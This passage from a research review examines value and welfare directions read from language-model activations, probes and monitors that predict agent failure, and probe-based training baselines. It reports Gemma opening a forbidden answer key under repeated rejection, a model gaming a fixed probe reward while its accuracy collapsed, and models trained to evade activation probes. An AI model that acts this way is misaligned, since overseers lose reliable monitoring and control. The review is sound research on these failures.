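Jiang and colleagues built a second direction, the *boundary axis*, by comparing the first paragraph after the player receives a +1 with the paragraph just before it, in which the player is still testing a guess. After preference training, the reading on this axis did rise for the preferred word in both the list and the reply. Adding the boundary axis to a word in the list raised the rate at which the original Qwen chose that word from 37.7% to 44.1%, while adding the value axis did not raise it. Jiang and colleagues infer that the boundary axis encodes how good something is in general, and that the value axis encodes how confident the model is in its course of action.

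That seems right, but it makes the names awkward. The player's expected reward jumps at the first +1, so the boundary axis comes from the contrast closest to a change in value. The value axis comes from a point where expected reward barely changes, and it behaves like confidence. Two directions built from the same conversations can therefore measure different things, which supports the worry that there are many ways to build an axis.

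The functional welfare axis is harder to separate from tone because it lines up with emotion concepts. The maze used neutral emoji, so the tone didn't come from there, but the direction may still reflect tone. Confidence alone doesn't explain this axis. On maths and general-knowledge questions, the reward vector was more active on correct answers than on wrong ones, even among answers given with similar confidence. This is the best evidence that either axis carries information about actual success. Han and colleagues did not test whether the axis also rises with the total reward of a run, as a true value estimate should.

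Another possibility, at least for the value axis, is that it partly tracks how well the model can predict its own text. Preference training makes the chosen word more probable, and fine-tuning does the same for answers in the style of the benchmark. Shuffled lines and single-letter names make code less predictable, while a strict output format leaves few options for the next token. Predictability would explain all these readings without any estimate of success. It doesn't obviously explain why steering changes Qwen's verdict on an unfinished solution, so it is probably only part of the explanation. Comparing words to which the model assigns equal probability would help show how much of the effect is due to predictability.

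The preference training gives some support to the remaining interpretation, progress relative to a goal, because the preferred words were arbitrary and the readings followed them. A direct test would keep the text fixed and change only the goal. For example, the same paragraph, containing a dash but no digits, could appear in two guessing games, one where the earlier feedback points to a dash and another where it points to a digit. The paragraph's tone is the same in both games, but it succeeds only in the first. The dash would also be more predictable in the first game, so this test would need the control for probability as well.

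Current evidence suggests that the value axis represents the model's confidence in what it is doing. The functional welfare axis looks more like a general scale from bad to good that also reflects whether answers are correct. No one has shown that either axis gives a number that matches expected return.

### The welfare reading and its critics

Han and colleagues define functional welfare as an estimate of how well or badly a system is doing relative to its goals. They do not claim that the system feels anything. Functional welfare in this sense is close to value under the goal the agent has learned.

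Jhaveri and colleagues object that this definition makes welfare too easy to attribute. A model that represents itself as failing might cheat, give up or carry on calmly, so an observer can predict little about its behaviour from the representation alone. They would reserve the term "welfare" for cases where a model behaves like a human or animal with high or low welfare, and where that behaviour varies with the model's representation of how well it is doing.

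Jhaveri and colleagues tested for such a state in Gemma 3 27B by repeatedly rejecting its answers. After four rejections of its replies to ordinary requests, another model rated Gemma's frustration at 4.58 out of 10, compared with 0.33 in matched conversations without rejection. They also took measurements with a reconstruction of Han and colleagues' axis and two emotion probes, and collected Gemma's own reports of its mood. All of these measures moved towards distress, but the situation that moved them most differed. For the axis it was ordinary requests, for the self-reports it was a hostile partner who kept changing its demands, and for a desperation probe it was a user in crisis, without any rejection. Jhaveri and colleagues think this points to a family of related states, which would make it hard to measure welfare from a single direction.

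Rejection also made Gemma misbehave more often. It misbehaved in 65% of trials after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies, mostly because it opened a forbidden answer key more often. The frustration and desperation probes helped to predict this misbehaviour. But steering Gemma towards desperation reduced misbehaviour by 4 percentage points, about as much as steering with a random vector of the same size. This experiment therefore gives no evidence that the probes found a cause of the misbehaviour, though the steering was weak and may have missed one.

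Xiao and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They argue that developers shape both a model and the indicators of its welfare, and that there is no outside check to show when the indicators are wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues reply that functional welfare doesn't require a hidden feeling behind it, and that attributing it to a model is justified if this helps predict behaviour. This answers the objection for functional welfare but leaves open whether anything matters to the model.

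Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, gives further conditions for an experience that feels good or bad. The state must concern something present or imagined, motivate an action such as continuing or stopping, and feed into further thinking instead of triggering the action directly. It must also be conscious. Butlin doubts that the action values of a Q-learning network qualify, because they are the end product of an evaluation and resemble feelings of motivation. A state that leads a model to reconsider its approach fits the functional conditions better, but we can't tell from the steering experiments whether it is conscious.

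## Whether probes read the run or the difficulty of the task

A probe can predict success by recognising which tasks are easy, without detecting anything about how a run is going. The value neurons' predictions from before the model started writing must have worked this way, and the same may be true of answer-correctness probes tested on one attempt per question.

A probe that reads only the difficulty of the task can still help an operator choose which tasks to attempt or give to a stronger model. But to decide whether to stop a run, the operator needs to know whether it is going worse than other attempts at the same task.

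### Splitting the pooled AUROC

Of all the pairs of a successful and a failed run that the AUROC compares, let λ be the share in which both runs come from the same task. The average over all pairs is then a weighted average of two parts:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-task AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-task AUROC

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, uses this formula to show that a pooled AUROC can be high even when the score doesn't distinguish between runs of the same task. If a score is the same for every run of a task, its within-task AUROC is exactly 0.5 because ties count half, however well the score ranks the tasks.

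Medical statisticians face the same issue when their patients come from different hospitals. *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* recommends measuring how well a model ranks patients within each hospital if doctors will use the model to make decisions there.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* gives an example with two programming tasks from Django, a web framework. An agent attempted each task ten times and solved one task nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor scores each run by its task's success rate, 0.9 or 0.1, without seeing the run itself.

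| Successful run | Failed run | Pairs | Credit per pair | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 1 | 81 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Easy task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 | 0 |

The predictor earns 90 points out of 100, so its pooled AUROC is 0.90. Here λ is 0.18 and the between-task AUROC is 81/82, or about 0.988:

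0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90

The share of same-task pairs, λ, shrinks as the number of tasks in the test set grows. If each of n tasks has the same number of runs and half of each task's runs succeed, λ is 1/n. With only one run per task, λ is zero and the pooled AUROC contains no same-task comparisons.

A probe may detect more than difficulty even when λ is small. If it detected that a run of an easy task would fail, it would rank that run below successful runs of other tasks too, which would raise the between-task AUROC. Detecting difficulty also raises the between-task AUROC, so the pooled AUROC can't show whether the probe is detecting how the run will end or how hard the task is.

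### How much difficulty alone can predict

Bulut measured how well difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is correct, using 192,315 solutions to 91,573 maths problems by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Each solution's score was the share of the *other* solutions to the same problem that were correct. For 92% of the problems there was only one other solution, so the score was 0 or 1. Even this crude proxy, which ignores the solution's text, had an AUROC of 0.873. Published probes of reasoning models have AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.95.

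The proxy uses the results of other attempts, which a probe doesn't have, so it shows only that difficulty could explain the published figures. To test this more directly, Bulut reconstructed a 2025 experiment by Joey David, in which a probe on a solution's first four tokens had an AUROC of 0.84. The reconstruction used 128 maths problems, each with 256 solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

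Because each problem had so many solutions, Bulut could test the same probe within problems, using the 22 that had enough successes and failures. The last column of the table is for a second probe, described below.

| Tokens written | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC | Within-task AUROC, second probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 | 0.490 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 | 0.526 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 | 0.486 |
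| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.556 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 | 0.524 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 | 0.521 |

The reconstruction reproduced the published result at four tokens, but among attempts at the same problem the probe did no better than chance (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), so a strong average signal within problems is very unlikely. The pooled AUROC also fell as the model wrote more, whereas we would expect it to rise if the probe were measuring how the attempt was going. Bulut attributes the fall to information about the question, which is still present in the activations at the first few tokens and then fades.

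A probe trained on all problems together might miss a signal about individual attempts because difficulty dominates its training data. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average activations and trained the second probe on what was left. This probe found a small signal, which peaked at 0.556 after 32 tokens.

With separate probes for each problem, the early signal was concentrated in three of the 22, where the AUROC after four tokens was between 0.78 and 0.92. In two of these, failed solutions were four to six times shorter than successful ones, apparently because the model sometimes answered without reasoning. The three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures, so most failures were not detectable from the start.

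Bulut also ran a pre-registered test, fixing the analysis before seeing the results. The test used two small models. Its baseline used only the identity of the model answering, the problem's official difficulty level and topic, and some simple features of the problem's text. Adding 15 summaries of the first 512 tokens, such as the model's average uncertainty, raised the AUROC from 0.828 to 0.853. But the test set had only 33 runs, and the 95% interval for the change is −0.054 to +0.167. That interval includes both no gain and a large one, so the within-problem comparison is much better evidence.

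### Coding agents

An agent's run might reveal more about whether it will succeed than the start of a maths solution does, because the agent acts and sees the results. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* tests this with repeated attempts at the same tasks, mostly in software engineering. Its pooled AUROCs compare pairs of successful and failed runs, and more than 99.93% of these pairs are from different tasks or different models.

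The largest collection has 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models. The team trained a predictor on observable features of each run, such as message lengths, error messages and the variety of tools used. They compared it with an oracle given only each model's failure rate on each task.

| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty oracle, sees no part of the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
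| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Someone who chose a monitor by its pooled AUROC would pick the oracle, which is useless for deciding whether to stop a run. Among the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the rise in the last column isn't only due to short runs dropping out.

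Stronger agents seem to fail less predictably. On 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion parameters, the within-task AUROC stayed at about 0.50 through the first 20 turns. In a third collection, with 17 models, it was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.50 for the two strongest. Weak agents may make more of the early, obvious mistakes that a monitor can detect. If so, monitors tested on weak agents will look better than they would on stronger agents, which people most want to monitor.

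Existing monitors did no better early in a run. The team rebuilt one called Automata and matched its published pooled AUROC of about 0.80 on complete runs, but its within-task AUROC was 0.507 after one turn. Another, EarlyEval, reached a pooled AUROC of 0.72 before the agent had done anything, but its within-task AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.52 after one step.

### Probing the agents' activations

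An agent's activations could contain signs of failure that don't yet show in its behaviour. The team looked for these signs in two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which each attempted the same 500 tasks ten times. They used the probes described earlier, trained on activations from four layers at four points in the run.

For Laguna, the within-task AUROC averaged 0.513, and no combination of turn and layer was distinguishable from chance after correction for the number of tests. For Qwen, the average was 0.509, and one combination remained significant after correction, with an AUROC of 0.551. The Laguna test was large enough to make an AUROC of 0.554 or more unlikely, but not large enough to rule out a weaker signal. It also left out runs longer than 16,000 tokens to save memory, so it provides little evidence about failures that develop slowly.

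The probes themselves worked. They perfectly detected a planted feature that encoded the outcome. They could also identify the software project an agent was working on, with an AUROC of up to 1.00, and recover the length of the run, with an R² of up to 0.98.

Length turned out to be the better predictor in pooled tests. The baseline that knew only how much text and how many turns had gone by beat Laguna's best probe at every point:

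| Turns | Baseline's lead over the best probe, pooled AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.093 |
| 5 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 0.029 |

Within tasks, the same baseline scored 0.502 to 0.503. It can beat the activations in a pooled test yet give an operator almost no information about which attempt will fail.

These results seem to conflict with *Doomed from the Start* (2026), which reports AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 after a single round for two small Qwen models in TextCraft, a text-based crafting game. Those figures come from ranking episodes from different tasks together, so task difficulty could explain them. Difficulty is a less natural explanation for the result in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where one model's AUROC rose from 0.591 after one round to 0.896 after three. A task doesn't get harder between rounds, although the set of unfinished episodes changes and difficulty may be easier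 to read from the model's representations later on. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the results also fit the finding that weaker agents fail more visibly. Comparing attempts at the same task would help show whether the probes read the run or the task's difficulty.

### When stopping a run early pays

*Disentangling* replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget to find out how good a monitor has to be. Each policy chose tasks, had the tokens used in the recorded runs deducted from its budget, and scored a point for each task solved. The best policies used success rates from another model to attempt the most promising tasks first. On the Qwen model's runs, one such policy solved 162 tasks with 2 million tokens, while taking the tasks in turn solved 53.

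Adding the Automata monitor to this kind of policy didn't help. With the monitor, the policy solved between 0.6 and 4.2 fewer tasks on average on Laguna's runs, a difference that could be due to chance. The team then simulated monitors of varying quality, each making its decision after five turns. Stopping runs early began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they had tested scored 0.50 to 0.55. For the large Qwen3-Coder model, even a perfect monitor didn't help with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens.

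The requirement is so high partly because a good policy starts with tasks the agent usually completes. Suppose the agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time, and a monitor stops half of the runs that would fail and a tenth of those that would succeed. Out of 100 runs, it stops 9 that would have succeeded and only 5 that would have failed, even though it is a good monitor, with an AUROC of about 0.82 if the scores of successes and failures are normally distributed with equal variance. A smaller budget probably raises the requirement because the policy spends it on even easier tasks.

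These thresholds apply when the goal is to save tokens. If a failed run could delete a database, it might be worth stopping many good runs to prevent one bad one, so a much weaker monitor could be useful.

### Signals that remain within a question

Other experiments do find information about the individual attempt. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs its layers four times for each token. The model answered logic questions about whether a statement was true, false or unknown. A probe read the first 48 tokens of each answer. The experiment left out answers that stated a conclusion within those tokens.

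Across 1,164 questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.683, compared with 0.681 for a baseline that used token probabilities and facts about the question, such as the number of steps in the proof. Difficulty could therefore explain the probe's pooled score. But when Kirin compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, and the baseline did so in 52%. The probe's 95% interval of 64% to 83% is above the 50% expected by chance, so the probe was detecting something about the attempt.

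The text contained the same information. A simple classifier that used only the words of the question and the same 48 tokens was right in 75% of the pairs. In most pairs, the incorrect answer stated its conclusion sooner than the correct one. The probe was right in 76% of these pairs but only 52% of the others. Both the probe and the classifier may have been detecting that the model was about to answer hastily, which is a fact about the run but not necessarily an estimate of success.

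The result also didn't clearly extend to other settings. The probe was right in 53% of pairs on school maths problems and in 57% of pairs on a related version of the model. Both intervals include 50%.

Signals are often stronger once the answer is complete. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) probed code-writing models, including DiffuCoder, a diffusion model, which fills in and revises many parts of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. They subtracted each problem's average activations, as Bulut did, and compared programs that passed their tests with failed programs for the same problem.

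| Model and text available to the probe | Probe, within-task AUROC | Best simple alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-RLTT, first 48 tokens | 0.74 | 0.75 (words in the text) |
| DiffuCoder, finished program | 0.84 | 0.84 (model's output probabilities) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, finished program | 0.68 | 0.70 (model's output probabilities) |

The DiffuCoder figure comes from only 19 problems, and the team chose the best layer using the same scores they report, which makes both probes look somewhat better than they are. Still, the table clearly shows that the probes pick up differences between runs of the same task, but in each case a method that doesn't use the activations does about as well.

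*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found a similar pattern with ten sampled answers per question. Its probe was well above chance among answers to the same question, but did worse there than overall on every dataset. Counting how many of the ten samples gave the same answer worked about as well as the probe.

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used a much larger dataset, with 144,000 solutions to hard maths problems from each of two Qwen3 models. At the end of a solution, their probe had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier using 11 features of the text. After they removed the effects of length, rated difficulty and three other variables, the probe's AUROC was still 0.72 to 0.73.

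This suggests that the probe picks up more than difficulty, but the result doesn't come from comparing solutions to the same problem. A benchmark's difficulty rating is only a rough guide to how hard a problem is for a particular model, so differences between problems could explain some of what remains. Most problems had four solutions, so the same data should allow a comparison within each problem.

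Subhnil and colleagues also tested whether probes could detect the step where a solution went wrong for good. They continued each failed solution many times from different points and looked for the last point from which the model could realistically recover. The true value drops close to zero there, so a good value estimate should drop too. For the larger model, the probe's output was lower at that step than at other steps in similar positions, but for the smaller model they detected no difference.

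The drop wasn't clear enough to locate the mistake. A probe trained to find the mistaken step came within two steps of it in 46.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for a rule that always guessed the same fraction of the way through the solution. The labels were noisy because they came from 4 to 16 continuations at each point, so a better probe might not have scored much higher.

### What a difficulty signal says about value

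A probe that reads only the difficulty of the task can still predict the value correctly at the start of a run, when the value is the agent's chance of solving the task. But if the agent later makes a fatal mistake on the easy Django task, the value falls to zero and the probe still outputs 0.9.

Subhnil and colleagues prove a more general version of this point. With unlimited data and flexibility, a probe trained on final outcomes will output the average value of all the partial solutions that produce the same activations. If the activations identify only the task, that average is the best available estimate, and it is correct on average but doesn't distinguish one run of the task from another.

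A low within-task AUROC can also mean that the outcome is still largely undecided. Suppose that after five turns, half the runs of a task have a 60% chance of success and the other half have a 40% chance. Even a perfect value estimate would then have a within-task AUROC of only 0.60. In Bulut's data, when one to three of four continuations from a partial solution succeeded, four new continuations from the same point also gave mixed results 58% of the time, which suggests that outcomes often remain undecided at that stage.

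It is less clear whether the agent itself represents the difficulty of its task. If the agent's representations identify the software project it is working on, a probe can learn from the training labels that runs on that project usually fail. The probe's predictions would then be accurate even if the agent had no expectation of failing.

Value can also rise during a run simply because the remaining work now fits the token limit. Bulut cut solutions off at various points and let the model continue for a fixed number of tokens, so a sudden rise in the success rate could have this cause rather than a breakthrough. To distinguish the two, Bulut compared these continuations with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. Only one of 178 problem-model pairs met the criteria for a breakthrough that a fresh attempt couldn't match. In all nine cases where the token totals matched exactly,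 continuing a partial solution still succeeded more often than starting again. But partial solutions mostly saved tokens, and a longer fresh attempt could usually do as well.

### Controls for a convincing study

To show that a probe reads the run rather than the difficulty of the task, a study needs several attempts at each task by the same model, with both successes and failures. It should report the within-task AUROC and λ alongside the pooled figure. The number of tasks with mixed outcomes matters more than the total number of runs, because attempts at the same task are not independent. Kirin's 73 pairs came from only 43 questions, which is why the interval is so wide.

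If there is only one attempt per task, the probe has to beat a baseline that uses information about the task, and a weak baseline makes this too easy. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a strong baseline from the prompt, the answer's text, the model's token probabilities and the answer's agreement with other samples. Adding activations raised the AUROC by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions, but by only about 0.004 on recalling cybersecurity identifiers, where the baseline was already close to perfect. This test shows whether activations add information, but not whether that information is about the task's difficulty or the particular attempt.

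The success rate of a task's other runs is a good measure of difficulty, but it distorts comparisons between runs of the same task. If nine of ten runs succeed, the other runs' success rate is 8/9 for each successful run and 9/9 for the failed one. A failed run always gets a higher score than a successful one by arithmetic alone, so the within-task AUROC is 0. Giving every run of a task the same average success rate avoids this.

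The probe should also use only information that a monitor would have at the time. Some studies test at a fixed fraction of the run, such as a quarter of the way through, but that point depends on the run's final length, which isn't known until the run ends. For Automata, testing a quarter of the way through gave an AUROC of 0.630, compared with 0.566 at a fixed turn covering about as much of the run. The run's final length alone gave 0.614.

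Finally, researchers can continue a sample of runs many times from the point where the probe reads them. The results estimate each run's expected reward at that point, which researchers can use to calculate the highest within-task AUROC any probe could reach. A probe at 0.54 is nearly perfect if that maximum is 0.55, since the outcome is still mostly undetermined, but if the maximum is 0.90, the probe misses most of the information that could already predict the outcome.

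## Using a decoded value estimate in training

A probe that detects only a task's difficulty can still help train the model, even though an operator can't use it to decide which run to stop. Training goes more smoothly when it accounts for the expected reward on each task, and that expected reward is the model's success rate on the task.

### Why training subtracts a baseline

*Policy-gradient* methods make an action more probable in proportion to the reward that follows it. Each update multiplies the reward by the gradient of log π(a|s), the direction of weight change that most increases the action's probability.

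Suppose a model with a single weight solves a problem by algebra or by trial and error, with equal probability. Algebra always earns 10 and trial and error always earns 9. The gradient is 0.5 for algebra and −0.5 for trial and error. The training procedure can subtract a number, the *baseline*, from the reward before multiplying:

| Baseline | Update after algebra | Update after trial and error | Average update |
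|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 9 × (−0.5) = −4.5 | 0.25 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | −0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30 | −20 × 0.5 = −10 | −21 × (−0.5) = 10.5 | 0.25 |
| The action's own reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a baseline, the updates push the model back and forth, and algebra's slight advantage emerges only over many attempts. With a baseline of 9.5, every update goes in the right direction. A baseline of 30 makes the updates noisier but leaves their average unchanged, because the two gradients average to zero and multiplying both by the same number doesn't change that. This no longer holds in the last row, where the baseline depends on the action and the model learns nothing.

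*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that a good baseline removes the variation in reward that is predictable from the state. When a language model's whole answer counts as one action, the state is the problem, so the ideal baseline is close to the model's success rate on that problem. Subtracting this baseline makes a success count as +0.1 and a failure as −0.9 on the Django task that the agent solves nine times out of ten. On the task it solves once in ten, a success counts as +0.9 and a failure as −0.1.

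A baseline therefore needs only the information that made many probes useless as alarms. Information about how well this particular answer is going would do harm, because it would move the baseline towards the answer's own reward.

### Critics and group averages

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) gets its baseline from a critic. For a language model, the critic is usually a second model of the same size, which Choi and colleagues say roughly doubles the resources needed for training. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) points out that a critic trained only on final outcomes has to infer from a partial answer both what the correct answer is and what the model will do next. To make this easier, the paper gives the critic other attempts at the same problem, with their rewards.

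Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs no critic. The model answers each problem several times, and the baseline is the group's average reward. This average includes the reward of the answer being scored, and a baseline that depends on that answer can bias the update. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that, in a version of GRPO that only subtracts the average, the update for a group of G answers is (G − 1)/G times what it would be if the baseline were the average of the other answers.

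The cost of GRPO is that repeated answers use up the budget for different problems. Choi and colleagues derive the variance of an update computed from N answers, with m answers per problem:

variance = (V_within + m × V_between) / N

V_within measures how much updates differ between answers to the same problem, and V_between measures how much the average update differs between problems. If V_within is 8 and V_between is 1, going from one answer per problem to eight raises the variance from 9/N to 16/N. The formula assumes the baseline is equally good in both cases, but in GRPO a smaller group makes the baseline noisier, so GRPO can't simply use one answer per problem.

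### How POISE works

Choi and colleagues' method, Policy Optimization with Internal State Value Estimation (POISE), replaces the critic with a linear probe on the model being trained. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The model writes two independent answers to each problem, and an automatic checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0.
2. For each answer, the method averages the activations in layer 19 over the last few tokens of the problem, and separately over the last few tokens of the reasoning. It adds three averages of the model's entropy, which measure how uncertain the model was about its next token. Training already computes these activations, so collecting them requires no extra pass through the model.
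3. The probe turns these inputs into an expected reward. The baseline for each answer is the probe's output for the *other* answer.
4. The model's weights change according to each answer's reward minus its baseline, with PPO's usual limit on the size of the change.
5. The probe is then refitted on recent answers, with the other answer's reward as its target.

Suppose an agent gives two answers to the same problem. The first is right and the second is wrong, and the probe outputs 0.7 for the first and 0.6 for the second. Each answer's baseline is the probe's output for the other answer, so the first answer's reward minus its baseline is 1 − 0.6 = +0.4, and the second's is 0 − 0.7 = −0.7. The two answers are independent given the problem, so neither can influence its own baseline, and the average update stays correct.

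A simpler method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), would use the other answer's reward as the baseline, giving +1 and −1. That baseline is also unbiased but much noisier. On a problem the model solves half the time, the reward minus the baseline has a variance of 0.5 with RLOO and 0.25 with a perfect estimate of the success rate.

The target in step 5 leaves out the reward of the answer that the probe reads, so the probe can usefully extract only how difficult the problem is for this model. The answer still helps because the model's reasoning contains information about that difficulty. In tests on new problems, activations from the reasoning predicted the success rate better than activations from the problem.

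### What POISE gained

Choi and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, on problems from six domains, including maths, code and logic. The table gives average scores over 17 benchmarks. DAPO is a refined version of GRPO.

| Method | Answers per problem | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 50.16 | 34.79 |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.42 | 48.32 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.75 | 47.96 |
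| PPO with a critic | 1 | 57.24 | 49.33 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.10 | 49.92 |

POISE, RLOO and DAPO each trained Qwen for two days on four H100 chips and OLMo for six days. RLOO is the cleanest comparison because it differs from POISE only in the baseline. POISE scored about 1.6 points higher than RLOO on both models.

POISE leads PPO by less than a point on both Qwen and OLMo, and each lead comes from a single domain. For Qwen, that domain is logic, which has two benchmarks. On the other 15, PPO averages 63.1 and POISE 62.9. For OLMo, the lead comes from two science benchmarks, and the methods tie at 51.3 on the rest. Leaving out a method's best domain is a harsh test, but it shows that the advantage isn't broad. A safer conclusion is that POISE roughly matches PPO without needing a second large model. That is a real saving, though Choi and colleagues don't measure it.

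They also compared the probe with a critic, training both on 4,096 examples and testing them on new problems. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the probe's predictions correlated better with the model's success rate than the critic's did. For Qwen on a set of maths problems, the correlation was 0.87 for the probe and 0.68 for the critic. The probe had an advantage, because its input included an answer as well as the problem, while the critic's input was only the problem. The critic was also a whole model, and a few thousand examples are very little for training one.

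A smaller experiment, with Qwen3-4B on maths alone, tested the parts of the method. The scores are averages over seven sets of competition problems:

| Baseline | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 25.8 |
| Probe reads the same answer that it scores | 40.7 |
| Probe reads only the problem | 47.5 |
| PPO's critic | 49.3 |
| Probe reads the other answer (POISE) | 50.1 |

Even a probe that reads only the problem comes within three points of the full method, though it also benefited from twice as many different problems per update.

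Letting the probe read the answer it scores lowers performance by more than nine points. This happens because, when the baseline b is a function of the answer, the average update is the one for a reward of r − b. Training then favours correct answers that the probe rates as unlikely to be correct.

### Rewarding a high probe score

Someone without a checker might instead reward the model for a high probe score. Yeung and Ramaswamy tried this in a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (2026). Their study was small. They used one arithmetic game and one training algorithm, and they tested the probe as a reward only on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters.

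In Countdown, the model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, using each number once. For 97, 11 and 46 with a target of 62, a correct answer is 97 − 46 + 11. After ordinary training with a checker, a linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted whether its answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC still averaged 0.93 when computed separately for each problem, so the probe reflected differences between attempts at the same problem as well as differences in difficulty. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score out of 16 raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

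Yeung and Ramaswamy then trained the model further with the probe's output as the only reward:

| Training step | Average probe score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 58% |
| 40 | 0.69 | 53% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 39% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32% |

Accuracy fell by 25 points while the probe score rose almost to its maximum. In a second run, which started from a model trained only to imitate worked solutions, accuracy on the first answer fell from 29.0% to 7.3%. That model learned to write in a style that had been associated with correct answers when the probe was trained, using phrases such as "step by step". For example, when asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, it answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

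The probe's weights stayed fixed during this training. Refitting the probe as the model changed, as POISE does, might have caught the trick. But refitting requires graded answers, and anyone with those can use the grades as the reward.

Multiplying the checker's score by the probe's output avoided the collapse. The checker scored wrong answers at 0.1 or less, so the model could not earn more than that without solving the problem, whatever its writing style. The resulting model got 61.1% of first answers right, compared with 58.3% after ordinary training, a difference that could be due to chance.

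Yeung and Ramaswamy also argue that the probe is safe as a baseline, because an answer can't raise its own update by changing another answer's baseline. They wrote the code but never ran the experiment, so the evidence for this use comes from POISE. When they repeated their experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they tested the probe's accuracy and its use in selecting answers, where it added 8.6 points, but not its use as a reward.

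Evidence from larger models supports the same conclusion. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) found that a model trained to evade some activation probes could also evade probes it had never been trained against. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) rewarded agents in ALFWorld, the household simulation, for predicting what they would observe next, though it did not use probes. For Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, prediction accuracy approached 100% while task success fell to zero.

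### Scoring single actions

POISE gives every token of an answer the same credit, so it can't show which step was responsible for a success. Researchers have proposed many ways to score each action separately for agents that take hundreds of actions. They usually judge a scoring method by training an agent with it, which takes a lot of compute and makes it hard to separate the effect of the scores' quality from the effects of other training choices.

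*QVal* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler and colleagues, 2026) tests the scores without training anything. It checks whether a method ranks actions in the same order as the Q-values of a strong reference policy. In an example from the project's data, *signalbench-alfworld*, an agent that has to put a pepper shaker in a drawer takes one from a cabinet. A good method should score this action above one that makes no progress. The scores don't have to match the Q-values. At B in the four-state world, where the Q-values are 0.72 for the careful path and 0.45 for the hasty path, a method that scores them 3 and 1 has the order right.

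The test covered 21 methods from seven families, in four environments with six open models. Simple prompting baselines consistently did better than the more elaborate methods in recent papers, and methods from the same family tended to score alike. The pattern held across model sizes and environments. *SignalBench*, which appears to be an earlier version of the same project, reports the same result. Anyone who wants to score actions from activations should therefore first check that the scores are better than those from a simple prompt.

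A probe that reads only the task's difficulty may be an excellent baseline, but it will do poorly on this test because it gives every action in a state the same score and so can't order them. The Q-values are also specific to the reference policy. An action that is best for a strong agent may be a poor choice for a weaker one that can't carry out the rest of the plan.

A test on fixed data also cannot show what happens once a model is trained to raise the scores. The Countdown probe ranked answers almost perfectly before it became the reward, and no one could have predicted the collapse from that ranking.

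## From a value estimate to an agent's goals

In training, a decoded value estimate only has to predict a reward that the developers have already chosen, but an auditor doesn't know what reward the agent is pursuing. Hänni described searching a model for "utility-shaped features" without labels, in the hope that if the model assigns utilities to outcomes, the features that behave like utilities store them.

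An observer can try to infer an agent's reward function from a value estimate that a probe reads from its activations, and then infer the agent's goal from that reward function. This can fail because the estimate also depends on the agent's beliefs, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, or because the observer's labels determined what the probe found.

### Separating goals from beliefs

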